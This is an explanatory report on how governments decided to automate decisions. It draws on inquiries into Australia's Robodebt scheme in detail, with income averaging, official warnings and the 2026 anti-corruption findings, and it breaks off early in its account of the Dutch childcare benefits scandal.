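# How governments decided to automate: evidence from inquiries into Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and similar failures

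## What a decision to automate is, and what inquiries can show about it

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or helps an official make one. Governments use such systems to calculate pensions, choose which tax returns to audit and flag benefit claims that look wrong. Some of these systems harm people because the builders made a mistake, such as using last year's rates to calculate this year's payments. Others work as the agency ordered but do harm because the agency automated a task that people should have kept doing.

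The decision to automate is the choice to give a task to an automated system at all. A rough way to tell whether a failure came from that decision or from how the system was built is to ask whether people would still have good grounds to object if the system had no bugs. If they would, the fault lay in the decision. The test does not always give a clear answer. Sometimes an agency's records do not contain the fact needed to apply the law, so no repair will make the output right. An engineer might call that an accuracy problem, but somebody also chose to go ahead with those records.

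Most research on these systems has asked whether their decisions are fair. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that researchers should first ask whether anyone is entitled to hold this power over people. In their view, anyone who debates a system's fairness has already accepted that its owner should have the power. They also respond to the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who holds that AI placed inside an already coercive system needs no new justification. A tax office, for example, could demand money before it bought any software. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that automation often changes who holds the power, because outside engineers end up settling points of policy, or changes what the power can do. Their reply is convincing where a contractor or a new source of data comes in, but less so where a program merely applies a formula that parliament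 wrote. They themselves accept that a power which is already legitimate may need no further justification.

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) warns against assuming that results in government depend mainly on the quality of the model, because agencies also have to fit a system to their legal duties and working routines. The Law Council of Australia, which represents the country's lawyers, told a Senate inquiry that administrative law (the law on how officials use their powers) still lacks a principled basis for saying which types of decision suit automation. The Council's evidence, in Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, included the view that some government decisions should be made only by humans. Withholding delegation means keeping a task, or just its final step, with people even where a system could do it.

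### Forms of automation

The type of automation depends on what happens to the system's output. Under full automation, the output takes effect without an official judging the individual case, as when a program calculates a pension from a formula in the statute and pays it. Risk scoring ranks people or applications by predicted error or fraud to select which ones officials check. For example, a tax office might score every return and have its auditors open the top thousand. With decision support, an official makes the decision using material from the system, such as a summary of a licence application. Any of these can use fixed rules, a statistical model trained on past cases, or a language model, which is AI that processes and generates text.

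Some agencies wrongly assume that a system does not count as automated if a person appears anywhere in the process, as the Ombudsman of New South Wales observed in *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector* (2024). In an example that FST Media reported, staff used a computerised check to approve garnishee orders, which take money from a debtor's wages or bank account. If all the "traffic lights" on the check were green, the reviewer approved the order without considering the debtor's file. By the definition above, these decisions were fully automated because nobody judged the case before signing.

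With risk scoring, the opposite error is to understate how much judgement has been automated. A score that determines who gets investigated takes over a good part of the judgement about whether to investigate, even though it settles nobody's entitlement and can look like a modest aid to staff. *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), from Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts federal bills, lists whether to commence an investigation first among its typical examples of decisions that need judgement.

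### Some law

Discretion is an official's legal power to weigh the circumstances of a case instead of applying a fixed rule. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making Better Practice Guide* (2025) explains that statutes often signal discretion with the word "may" or a standard such as "fit and proper person". The official decides both whether a circumstance exists and how much it should count. A program that applies predetermined criteria risks fettering the discretion, which means fixing in advance a judgement that parliament wanted someone to make case by case. In 2004 an Australian advisory body, the Administrative Review Council, concluded that systems that make decisions, rather than help officials make them, generally suit only decisions without discretion. The courts have not settled whether a person must exercise every discretion. Until they do, the Commonwealth Ombudsman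 advises agencies not to automate discretions unless they have independent legal advice.

The legal basis is the law that permits an agency to make the decision in that way, by a person or a machine. An agency can have permission to make a decision without having permission to automate it. In Australia, OPC advises that a system that itself makes a decision under legislation needs express authority in that legislation. The provision must also name a human office-holder, by position, who has ultimate responsibility, and the usual wording treats the machine's decision as that person's own. This gives a claimant someone to hold responsible for the output, but it does not identify the person who chose to automate, who may have left years before.

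An override is an official's power to replace the system's output with another decision. Its value depends on whether the official has the time to read the case file and the standing to reject the system's output.

When the burden of proof is reversed, a person must disprove a system's finding that the agency formerly had to prove. An agency that believes someone owes it money must ordinarily establish the debt. With the burden reversed, it sends a letter stating an amount, and that amount stands unless the person can produce payslips from years ago. An agency could do this without software, but software makes it easy to do to a great many people at once, and the work of checking shifts from the agency to them.

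### The choices inside the decision

A decision to automate is usually a series of choices by different people, several of whom may never meet.

1. Ministers or officials name a problem. They might describe one and the same backlog as fraud that goes unpunished or as earnings that staff cannot check in time, and the two descriptions invite different remedies.
2. They choose among options. Software competes with hiring staff, simplifying the rule, getting better data and leaving things as they are. Much rests on the business case, the estimate of costs and savings that an agency uses to win approval. If it counts the wages saved and leaves out appeals and corrections, automation will look cheaper than it is.
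3. Lawyers check the law, or nobody asks them to. They need to look for both permissions, and for any discretion that the system would flatten.
4. The agency tests the system, on some set of cases and against some standard. It matters a good deal whether anyone said beforehand what result would stop the project.
5. Someone with authority approves it. That may be an agency head, a minister or a cabinet, and they will normally be relying on a summary that somebody else wrote.
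6. The agency continues after warnings. Complaints, lost appeals and worried staff each give it an occasion to stop, and carrying on is a choice even if no minute records it.

The order of these choices varies, and an early choice can close off a later one. Once a minister has counted the savings in a budget, a lawyer's doubts threaten that budget. The Commonwealth Ombudsman warns agencies that automation is "not purely an IT project" and wants lawyers, policy staff and the people who run the service to advise on any decision to automate. But being asked for advice does not give someone the power to block a decision, so for each choice it helps to distinguish the people who could only object from those who could refuse.

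### Who investigates, and with what powers

Governments make most of these choices internally, in emails and briefings that outsiders do not see. The public learns about them largely from official investigations, whose powers differ.

A royal commission is an inquiry that the government appoints, in Australia through the Governor-General. Australia's *Royal Commissions Act 1902* has always let commissioners summon any person to give evidence and produce documents. Witnesses do not get the protection against self-incrimination that they would have in court, according to the Rule of Law Education Centre's *Royal Commissions*, and the commission may accept evidence that a court would not. But its findings are not binding. It cannot determine guilt or legal rights, as the law firm Lander & Rogers points out.

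A parliamentary inquiry answers to the legislature. In the Netherlands, the House of Representatives can open one by majority vote without consulting the government. Witnesses, including ministers, must appear and testify under oath, usually in public, and risk prosecution for perjury, as the House's *Parliamentary inquiry* sets out. The committee can also requisition files. The House has lighter forms of inquiry too, such as the ordinary parliamentary investigation, in which members cannot hear witnesses under oath, a difference stressed in the House's *The right of investigation and inquiry*. The committee reports to the House, which decides what to do, an awkward arrangement because the House may have passed the laws that caused the trouble.

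An ombudsman is an independent official who investigates complaints about government agencies and can often investigate without one. Australia's federal ombudsman has powers similar to a royal commission's, including the power to take sworn evidence and compel the production of documents, but works in private and can only make recommendations. If an agency ignores a recommendation, the next step is a report to the Prime Minister and Parliament, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Functions and Decision-Making Powers of the Ombudsman*. The Attorney-General can also certify, on public interest grounds, that the ombudsman is not entitled to particular information. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Investigations Policy* (2023) adds that the matter would have to be very serious.

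National auditors examine how government spends money and whether its operations work. Under the *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019), the standard of their international organisation, INTOSAI, they should have direct and free access to every document they need, and freedom to publish what they find. According to its preamble, no audit institution meets the declaration's ideal in full. Auditors report findings and make recommendations, but only some can impose sanctions.

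Of these bodies, only a court can make a binding decision. It can declare a debt unlawful and order the agency to stop collecting it. But it rules on the dispute the parties bring, using the evidence they put forward. A judge can find that a system had no legal basis without learning who proposed it or what other options were considered. If the parties settle, the court may never rule on whether the system was lawful.

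### Why the choice to automate sits at the edge

An inquiry must keep to its terms of reference, the written statement of what it is to examine. *Unpacking the Robodebt Royal Commission* (IPAA Queensland, 2023) notes that a royal commission's terms rest on the government's own advice. The ministers of the day therefore have a say in how far back the commission looks. Other bodies have limits in their founding rules. Unless legislation requires auditors to question a policy, INTOSAI has them examine only how government carries it out. Australia's federal ombudsman cannot investigate what ministers do. Tasmania's ombudsman cannot take up a matter where a government policy "is clearly being implemented as intended", according to the Hobart Community Legal Service's *What Can the Ombudsman Investigate?*. That exclusion comes close to covering an automated system that works as ordered but should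 never have been given the task.

Much of the useful evidence comes from exceptions to these limits. New Zealand's ombudsmen cannot investigate a minister's decision but can look into the official advice behind it, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. In Australia, the federal ombudsman may consider the policy or law that enabled an agency's action and recommend changing it. Investigators who may not judge a decision can therefore still make public the documents others need to judge it.

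Sometimes the terms of reference do focus on the choice itself. The Robodebt Royal Commission was expressly instructed to find out who was responsible for the scheme's design, development and establishment. In *Establishment of the Royal Commission into Robodebt*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese added the question of why those people had thought the scheme necessary. In the Netherlands, a first parliamentary inquiry into childcare benefits revealed what had happened but left open how it could have happened, and the House gave that question to a later committee, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*.

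### Failure and hindsight

Inquiries follow failures. The historian Ronald Kroeze, in Radboud University's *More than ever the coronavirus inquiry aims to focus on learning lessons*, describes the Dutch parliament using its strengthened right of inquiry when a major scandal arose. Systems that work tolerably well, or that agencies quietly drop, seldom get a royal commission, so the evidence comes disproportionately from disasters. In the New South Wales mapping exercise, for example, agencies reported between the researchers' survey and publication that they were no longer considering a small number of the systems they had listed, mostly ones still at the planning stage. The NSW Ombudsman could only suggest possible reasons. Participation was voluntary and the office had chosen not to use its coercive powers, so any warnings or test results behind those withdrawals stayed inside the agencies.

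Inquiries are also written with hindsight. Once the harm is public, an official's doubtful email can look like a clear warning. Witnesses also know the outcome, and have reasons to remember themselves as either worried or uninformed. Documents from the time are the best correction, because they show how specific a warning was, who received it and what they replied. The Robodebt Royal Commission's report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes emails and briefs at length because direct evidence of what happened was so lacking. Even a full set of documents is incomplete, since officials settle a lot by talking, and an option that someone ruled out in conversation before the first briefing may leave no record.

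## Robodebt in Australia

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. Software compared what people on benefits said they had earned with what their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed and the person did not clear up the difference, the government demanded money back. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. It was published under a later government, which had campaigned on holding an inquiry.

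The Department of Human Services paid benefits and collected overpayments, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for policy, including the rules and legislation. Much of what follows depends on what officials in one department told officials in the other. The National Anti-Corruption Commission, a federal body, investigated six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. Its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), gives the most detailed account of these exchanges and reconstructs the approval email by email.

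### Income averaging

Australia calculates benefits fortnightly. A benefit shrinks as the recipient earns more, and the law counts income in the fortnight in which the person "first earned, derived or received" it. The tax office, however, had annual totals. Income averaging, also called income smoothing, divides the annual total equally among the year's fortnights and treats the result as the person's income in each one.

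Here is a simplified example. A casual worker stays on an employer's books all year but gets shifts in only 13 of the 26 fortnights. She earns A$1,000 in each of those, or A$13,000 in total. In the other 13 fortnights she earns nothing, claims a benefit and truthfully reports no income. Suppose she may earn A$100 a fortnight before her benefit falls, and then loses 50 cents for every further dollar. She has received exactly what the law allows. Averaging gives a different answer:

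- Averaged income per fortnight: A$13,000 ÷ 26 = A$500
- Apparent overpayment per fortnight on benefit: (A$500 − A$100) × 0.50 = A$200
- Apparent debt: 13 × A$200 = A$2,600

If she really had earned A$500 in each of those 13 fortnights and hidden it, she would owe the same A$2,600, so no one could tell from the annual total whether she had reported her income honestly.

Australian officials had averaged incomes for more than 30 years before Robodebt. An experienced compliance officer would first ask the recipient and the employer for fortnightly details, and would average only if those enquiries failed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that this practice had apparently led to few, if any, overestimates or complaints.

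Robodebt kept the income averaging but dropped most of the enquiries. The agency sent people a letter about the discrepancy and invited them to disprove it, which reversed the burden of proof. Someone who never saw the letter could end up with a debt calculated from averaged income.

### A backlog and a shortcut

The idea came from inside Human Services, before any minister asked for it. In early 2014 Jason Ryman, a director in the agency's compliance branch, led discussions about how to modernise its checks. A paper of 28 March 2014 on simplifying the process contained the main features of the scheme. The agency would tell people about the tax office data, warn them that it might create a debt, and apply the data if they did nothing. In comments on the paper a few days later, Ryman asked why the agency needed further verification to use data from a trusted third party. He also noted that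 the agency would have to make some assumptions about smoothing for earnings.

Agency officials wanted to solve a workload problem. By October 2014 the agency had 866,857 data matches from three tax years that nobody had examined. In November an official wrote that it had the staff to process about 30,000 of the highest-risk reviews that year. At that pace the backlog alone would have taken nearly 29 years to clear, and the latest tax year had brought matches for another 260,000 people. Much of the work in a review was getting information from employers and recipients, so a review without that step was far cheaper.

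As early as July 2014, one of the agency's own lawyers raised concerns about the accuracy of the debts and suggested that letters mention a possible debt without giving a figure. Ryman wrote that this "would appear to defeat the purpose". A colleague later described a consensus, after many conversations with the lawyers, that inaccurate debts were an existing risk and that reviews and appeals dealt with it. These are a weak safeguard against this error because they help only people who realise that the figure is wrong and can still prove what they earned, and the new process would cover earnings as far back as 2010.

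Officials did test the method on paper. In late November 2014 one of them calculated hypothetical debts for the 2010–11 tax year and found that averaging produced an overpayment in 94% of cases. This shows how readily the method generates debts, but not how many of those debts people owed. According to a more informative memo the following month, averaging increased debts by 13.06% across the 866,857 records. Since the people and their wages were the same, officials had evidence that the method itself changed what people appeared to owe. The overall percentage also does not show how accurate individual debts were, and one might be about right while another was wholly false. The National Anti-Corruption Commission does not mention anyone agreeing on a level of error at which to stop.

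In the draft budget proposal of December 2014, the compliance branch acknowledged that averaging would require a change in departmental policy. In a checklist on the last page, it answered that legal risk had been assessed and that the proposal did not require legislation. The investigators found no evidence that any of the agency's lawyers had been consulted on the draft or the checklist. The branch may still have sincerely believed that no legislation was needed. Several people there thought a section of the Social Security Act already allowed them to average income, and they continued to think so after others told them they were wrong.

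### The objection next door

The policy department heard about the proposal at a meeting on 14 October 2014. Two of its officials who attended meetings that month later testified that they had thought the idea laughable, or so bad that it made them want to swear. Neither told Human Services this, and its staff came away thinking the policy department was interested.

On 7 November David Mason, a policy official there, put the objection in writing. He said the method was inconsistent with legislation that required income to be assessed fortnightly, so the debts could be legally wrong. He could not see how anyone would defend them before a tribunal or court, particularly as Human Services had the power to get the real figures from employers. He also warned that some debts would be too high, that the process might discourage people from appealing, and that it misled them by suggesting they could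 challenge a debt only by supplying evidence.

The formal legal advice took another six weeks and amounted to a single sentence. On 18 December Simon Jordan, a lawyer in the policy department, wrote that a debt calculated by smoothing "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". This was much softer than Mason's advice, and the word "may" left room to argue that the method was lawful. Before the advice arrived, Murray Kimber, a branch manager, had told colleagues that the department would drop the proposal and inform Human Services once it had the advice. The advice came just before the Christmas shutdown, and nobody passed it on to Human Services.

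### The minister's brief

Scott Morrison became Minister for Social Services on 23 December 2014. A week later Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, briefed him on the agency's work, and he asked for options to protect the integrity of welfare spending, especially against fraud. Human Services already had a proposal it could fit to his request. Most people in the agency's backlog were suspected only of misreporting their pay. The evidence before the Royal Commission was that welfare fraud was minuscule, according to a summary of the commission's report that DFAT, the Australian foreign ministry, released under freedom of information law.

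Mark Withnell, the general manager responsible for business integrity at Human Services, prepared the brief under Malisa Golightly, a deputy secretary. They estimated savings of A$1.2 billion, more than the cost of everything else in the brief. Officials repeatedly rewrote the description of the proposal over the next ten weeks. The table follows two pieces of information through the drafts that the National Anti-Corruption Commission collected.

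| Date | Document | Income averaging | Need to change the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2014 | Draft budget proposal | Described | "No" on the checklist |
| 15 January 2015 | Draft brief | Described | Possible |
| 22 January 2015 | Revised description of the proposal | Removed | Removed |
| 12 February 2015 | Final brief to Morrison | Absent | Needed, on the policy department's advice |
| 25 March 2015 | Paper for the Cabinet committee | Absent, with an assurance that income assessment would not change | No warning |

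The first removal came after the policy department objected to the proposal. On 20 January the department told Human Services in writing that neither current policy nor legislation supported it. Two days later Andrew Whitecross, one of the department's managers, told Withnell by telephone that an average could point to a possible discrepancy, but that officials would need more information to establish that the agency had overpaid someone in a given fortnight. He added that small discrepancies were unlikely to reflect misreporting and were not worth the cost of an investigation.

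Whitecross in effect proposed that software select cases and officials check them, which was less likely to produce false debts. By Whitecross's account, which nobody contradicted, Withnell did not dispute his criticisms. Withnell replied that Human Services did not have the staff to gather the information needed for those checks, and that it would not reach A$1.2 billion if it left out the smaller discrepancies. His objection was therefore that the alternative would cost more and recover less.

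That afternoon a member of Ryman's team drafted a question asking the agency's lawyers whether anything prevented the use of averaged income in the new process. Ryman told her to hold it because he thought "we are very safe" on the policy advice they had. The lawyers had answered three questions about the project a week earlier, but had not been asked whether averaging was lawful. Within an hour of Ryman's reply, Withnell sent Golightly a description of the proposal that did not mention smoothing or legislative change.

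The policy department got half of this restored. It asked for a statement that the approach would involve legislative change, and it warned that the savings were at the upper end of what was realistic. Golightly complained about the department's forceful wording but accepted a sentence about legislation. Withnell told her that they could still do the work under existing arrangements at a higher cost. She replied that they might keep that "up our sleeve" as a contingency. The final brief did mention, in general terms, that existing arrangements were an option.

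Morrison signed the brief on 20 February 2015, agreeing that the two departments should develop the proposal and keep working on the policy and legislative changes. He therefore had a warning that the law needed to change, but the brief did not use the word "averaging" or explain what was wrong with it. How much he understood is disputed. The Royal Commission concluded that the wording contemplated averaging and that Morrison knew it, while the later corruption investigation cleared him of corrupt conduct.

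### From the brief to Cabinet

The legal warning now made a quick budget measure difficult. Marise Payne, the minister in charge of Human Services, had written a question in her notes on 2 February about what the government could do without legislating. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary in the policy department, testified that Golightly told her around 25 February that Morrison wanted a version that needed no legislation. Wilson replied that the government could not change how it calculated income without amending the law.

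On 27 February Withnell met Kimber and another policy official, Paul McBride, and outlined a revised proposal. He later admitted telling them that it would not use averaging to calculate debts, and McBride confirmed this. Scott Britton, Ryman's superior at Human Services, also attended but remembered no such statement. He said it would have surprised him because he had always understood averaging to be the essence of the proposal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that Withnell had given the assurance.

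After the meeting, Withnell had Ryman change the draft Cabinet proposal. Ryman removed an explanation that the system would spread income equally over the period of employment and replaced it with a sentence beginning "The new approach will not change how income is assessed". He also marked on the checklist that no legislative amendment was required. Human Services later built a system that averaged income.

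Some policy officials remained uneasy. On 4 March one of their lawyers advised that the package as a whole, which had several other parts, would need at least some amendments. The department tried to have this noted in the proposal, but it sent its comments through budget staff. One message took three days to reach Ryman, and another seems never to have reached him. On 5 March Kimber wrote directly to Britton that the proposal had to indicate the need for legislation. Britton acknowledged the email, but Human Services added nothing to the proposal.

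The investigators could not establish why. Britton and Ryman may have been confident they were right. They may also have misread advice that arrived the next day from the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's own law office. The office had concluded that the constitutional risk was low and that the spending needed no new law. But a government can have authority to spend money on a system without authority to calculate debts the way the system does, and Ryman testified that he understood the difference.

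By 24 March, the policy department's list of likely legislative changes included none for the income matching. Ryman took this as agreement, but one would expect the same list from officials who had been told that averaging had been removed.

The proposal went to the Expenditure Review Committee, the Cabinet committee that decides on budget measures, on 25 March 2015. It was contained in one of the social services portfolio's 51 budget proposals. In the weeks before a budget, the committee met constantly, for four to six hours at a time, and worked from summaries, paying little attention to the attachments. The day before the 25 March meeting, McBride had noted that the prime minister's department supported the measure but the Finance Department did not. The committee approved it. The paper did not disclose that the system would average incomes, or that the policy department had advised that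 this was inconsistent with the law.

### Pilot and launch

Human Services began work on a pilot in April 2015. On 1 May the official responsible for its means-test policy supported the process, provided that people could declare their income for each fortnight and that averaging remained the last resort. The project team had told her that it would apply the averaged figure to anyone who failed to respond. The term "last resort" still seemed to fit, even though an officer no longer had to exhaust other sources before averaging was used, as the old practice had required.

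The policy department had several chances to notice the averaging. A draft report on the pilot in August 2015 made it obvious, but Human Services does not appear to have shared the draft with the department. In February 2016, Human Services sent Kimber material for a ministerial brief that described the tax data as the primary evidence "rather than just a trigger". The investigators thought that anyone who read this carefully would have realised, or at least suspected, what the system did. Kimber forwarded the material, and Wilson returned it with small corrections. Wilson later testified that she did not remember seeing it and had believed until January 2017 that there was no averaging.

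Meanwhile, the government kept enlarging the scheme. In December 2015, before the online system was finished, it added two more tax years and counted on savings of A$1.3 billion over three years. During the 2016 election campaign, it promised to add three more tax years.

Britton, who ran the project day to day, testified that he had resisted Golightly's demands to launch because the software was incomplete, the letters were poor, and many recipients could not deal with the agency online. He went on leave in September 2016 and learned while away that the department had ended the pilot and gone live. He found a job elsewhere within about two months.

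### The decision to continue

Some warnings had already come from outside the project. In May and June 2016 staff were discussing a tribunal decision that set aside a debt and depended on whether the agency needed fortnightly pay details. Later in June, however, the tribunal ruled in a different case that averaging was reasonable where there was no better information. The agency's lawyers also advised that month against automatically adding a 10% recovery fee to the debts of people who had not responded. The law made an exception for people with a reasonable excuse, and failing to respond did not show that someone lacked one.

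In November 2016 an appeal over a debt of A$2,495 was heading for a hearing at the tribunal's second tier. A Human Services lawyer advised waiving the whole debt. Defending it would have cost more than it was worth, but he also noted that the case might raise questions about the averaging process. Settling was reasonable for that one debt, but it meant that the second tier did not rule on the averaging method used for all the other debts.

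Complaints about Centrelink debts and data matching nearly tripled in December 2016, and by early January 2017 Robodebt was widely reported. In the *Sydney Morning Herald*, the journalist Peter Martin wrote that the agency was dividing annual wages by 26 and so overstating what people had earned in the fortnights when they were on benefits. Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull forwarded the article to Alan Tudge, by then the minister for Human Services, so the objection had now reached both of them. Tudge replied that the agency did not simply average everyone's income across 26 fortnights, but he agreed that it had made recipients more responsible for explaining discrepancies.

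Human Services paused the system that month and used the pause to work on recipients' problems with the letters and online forms, the subject of most complaints. Karen Harfield, a senior official who had recently taken over the rollout, testified that she had suggested declaring a major incident so that the agency could check whether its original assumptions still held. She said Golightly angrily dismissed the idea.

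One official, Barry Jackson, who was filling in for Campbell over the holidays, asked what legal authority there was for averaging. He had heard that the agency had always done this. The question went to Mark Gladman, an acting general counsel, who thought the arguments his office could find for averaging were "weak". On 10 January, Gladman drafted a request for outside advice from the Australian Government Solicitor. The Royal Commission later found that Campbell had told officials that month to stop responding to a request for legal advice, in order to keep the scheme's unlawfulness from the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated the allegation and concluded that she had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

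The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and reported in April 2017 that the system was operating consistently with legislation and policy. Human Services then resumed. But the Ombudsman had reached that conclusion without a true account of the 2014 advice. The Royal Commission found that officials from the policy department failed to mention the advice when they met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January. When the Ombudsman's office asked for legal advice in February, the department supplied the 2014 advice in a single document with new advice from 2017. The Royal Commission considered the 2017 advice wrong and the product of pressure on the lawyer who wrote it.

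According to the Royal Commission, the covering explanation made three false claims: that Human Services had adjusted its use of averaging after the policy department raised concerns in 2015, that the policy department had therefore dropped its view that the law needed to change, and that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal. Jordan's original instructions would have exposed this, but the department withheld them. An ombudsman can compel an agency to produce a document, but must first suspect that it exists. The Royal Commission later recommended a legal duty on departments to use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman.

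In 2017 Human Services had also hired the consultancy PwC to help with the scheme's problems. The Royal Commission found that the department paid in full for a report it never received, and that Campbell had told PwC not to provide it. When the corruption investigators asked PwC for its records, it produced eight documents, none of which mentioned such an instruction. In 2018 Renée Leon, Campbell's successor, raised concerns with the department's chief counsel, Annette Musolino, about whether the scheme was lawful, but it continued for another year.

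In September 2019, almost five years after Jordan wrote his sentence, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of the averaging did not comply with social security legislation. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. It settled a class action in 2020 and reduced to zero every debt it had raised wholly or partly through averaging, according to the Robodebt Royal Commission.

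### The 2026 findings

The Royal Commission made adverse findings about six people in a sealed chapter of its 2023 report and referred them to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first decided to take no action. After complaints, the anti-corruption body's inspector found that its commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and an independent delegate reopened the matter.

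In its March 2026 report, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell intentionally misled officers of the policy department in 2015, while the submission to the Cabinet committee was being prepared, and that Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation. It concluded that the other four, Scott Morrison, Kathryn Campbell, Annette Musolino and policy department official Catherine Halbert, did not engage in corrupt conduct.

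The commission made these findings on the balance of probabilities. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, and a criminal court could not have used their key admissions. The commission judged only whether particular people had acted corruptly at particular moments, so clearing four of them does not imply that the scheme was lawful or that they had handled it well.

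### Deceit, or a question nobody asked

Some of the evidence suggests that the approval process was sound and that dishonest people defeated it. InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023) reports that Commissioner Catherine Holmes condemned the "dishonesty and collusion" behind the scheme. The Ombudsman's 2017 report fits this explanation, and the events of February 2015 fit it well. The policy department understood the law and had objected in writing, but its senior officials relaxed when Withnell told them that averaging had been dropped. Had he told them the truth, they would probably have insisted on a warning, and ministers would have had to choose between changing the law and giving up much of the savings.

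Deceit does not account well for how the scheme began or why it lasted. The deceit came late. By 27 February 2015, Human Services had spent a year designing a system around income averaging, and its staff had discussed the idea quite openly. Human Services described the tax data as its primary evidence in February 2016, and a newspaper reported the flaw in January 2017, yet the scheme ran until late 2019. The process was also easy to defeat, because the officials who wanted the measure filled in the legal checklist themselves and no lawyer had to sign it.

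A different explanation is that the process did not require anyone to ask whether the task should be automated. In the preface to the Royal Commission's report, included in Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, Holmes found it "remarkable how little interest there seems to have been" in ensuring the scheme was legal, and noted how rushed it was. The forms had places for costs, constitutional risk and legislation, but did not require anyone to consider whether annual data could support a decision about a fortnight, or whether failure to answer a letter was evidence of a debt.

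Besides its proposals on automation in general, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that every new budget proposal state whether carrying it out lawfully would require a change in the law, apart from any law needed to authorise the spending. Officials would have to attach any legal advice on this question and document the assumptions behind the savings they expected from compliance measures. The anti-corruption investigators reported that the government had since acted on the recommendations about the budget process, and saw no need to add their own.

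Some officials did question the proposal. Mason did so, in substance, in November 2014. In January 2015 a colleague of his warned that a significant proportion of the debts could be wrong, and in March others worried about reversing the onus of proof. Whitecross had proposed another way of doing the work. These officials could object to the proposal but could not stop it. They mostly raised their concerns with each other, the department's lawyers or Human Services, and the lawyers treated the matter as a question of which amendments the proposal would need. None of these concerns reached the Cabinet committee, which could have refused the proposal.

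If everyone had been honest and Parliament had changed the law to permit averaging, the worker in the example would have lawfully owed A$2,600 for income she did not have in the fortnights when she claimed. A proper legal check would have stopped the actual scheme, but not this lawful version. Deceit is the better explanation of how the paper got through on 25 March 2015. The missing question better explains why Human Services wrote such a proposal in the first place, and why it spent the 2017 pause improving its letters. It is impossible to know whether ministers would have rejected an honest paper. The expected savings were A$1.2 billion, and they approved the measure even though the Finance Department did not support it.

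## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years the Dutch tax administration wrongly stopped parents' childcare benefits and demanded repayment, often because of a small mistake or a missing document. It treated many of these parents as fraudsters. A parliamentary committee's 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, as the Dutch cabinet recalled in 2024.

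The Dutch tax administration used a risk scoring model from April 2013 to November 2019 to select cases, which officials then decided. Unlike Robodebt's software, the model did not calculate debts. Parliament had passed the benefits law eight years before the administration began using the model. Even so, people often cite the scandal as a case of an algorithm ruining lives, and Amnesty International called its report on the subject *Xenophobic Machines*.

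### Paid first, settled later

The childcare benefit covers part of what parents pay for childcare, and parents on low incomes get the most. Toeslagen, which was then the benefits office of the tax administration, pays it in advance as a provisional award, based largely on what parents report about their income and hours of care. After the year ends, the office sets the final amount and reclaims any excess. A parent who gets a pay rise in March and reports it in December may owe money without having meant to cheat.

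The General Income-Dependent Schemes Act of 2005 governs this benefit and three others. The office pays them on a mass scale using software with the legal conditions built in. The software drafts an award for each household, and once a month the office issues the awards as formal decisions. Staff could not look at them all, so the office issued a great many fully automatically.

A second, broader parliamentary inquiry, the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), traced much of the suffering to how the cabinet and parliament had designed such laws. The laws made individuals responsible for providing complicated information correctly, and a mistake could force them to repay a very large sum.

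Parents have to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. Until October 2019, if an official found that a parent had left a small part of that contribution unpaid, or that some information was missing, the office could treat the whole award as unjustified and reclaim it. The finance ministry described this practice in a letter to parliament of 8 December 2021 (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021).

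Suppose that a year of childcare costs €10,000 and the benefit covers 90% of it. The parent should contribute €1,000 but pays only €900.

- Under a proportionate rule, the benefit would be 90% of the €9,900 actually paid, or €8,910. The parent would repay €90.
- Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent would repay €9,000.

An official working from a paper file would have reached the same €9,000. The ministry has since called this application of the law too strict, which suggests that officials had some room to apply it differently. The administrative courts could have required this, but according to the inquiry, they ignored results they knew were devastating.

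### The return on enforcement

Over the years, governments told the agencies that run social security and benefits to make large savings and let them decide where. The House of Representatives found that these cuts led agencies to use business cases. If an agency can show that extra checks will recover more than they cost, it can defend them even when money for everything else is short. The inquiry concluded that the prospect of recovering money gave agencies an incentive to look for more fraud, "even where none existed".

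The repayment rule made such checks look far more profitable. In the example above, a check recovers €9,000 under the all-or-nothing rule and €90 under the proportionate one. The amount recovered does not show whether the office stopped a fraudster or ruined a parent who fell €100 short.

There was real fraud too, and paying benefits in advance made it easy. In what became known as the "Bulgarian fraud", people signed up in the population register, opened a bank account and applied for benefits they had no right to, and the office paid them. The police had begun investigating in December 2011, according to a chronology the Kabinet (2013) sent to parliament. The later inquiry found that members of parliament and journalists then pushed for a tougher policy.

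### A model in a long weekend

On 25 April 2013, the tax administration's management team decided to start using a risk classification model early because of the Bulgarian fraud. It signed a contract with the consultancy Deloitte the next day. Between 27 and 30 April, the long weekend of King Willem-Alexander's investiture, staff developed the model further, tested it and prepared to use it immediately.

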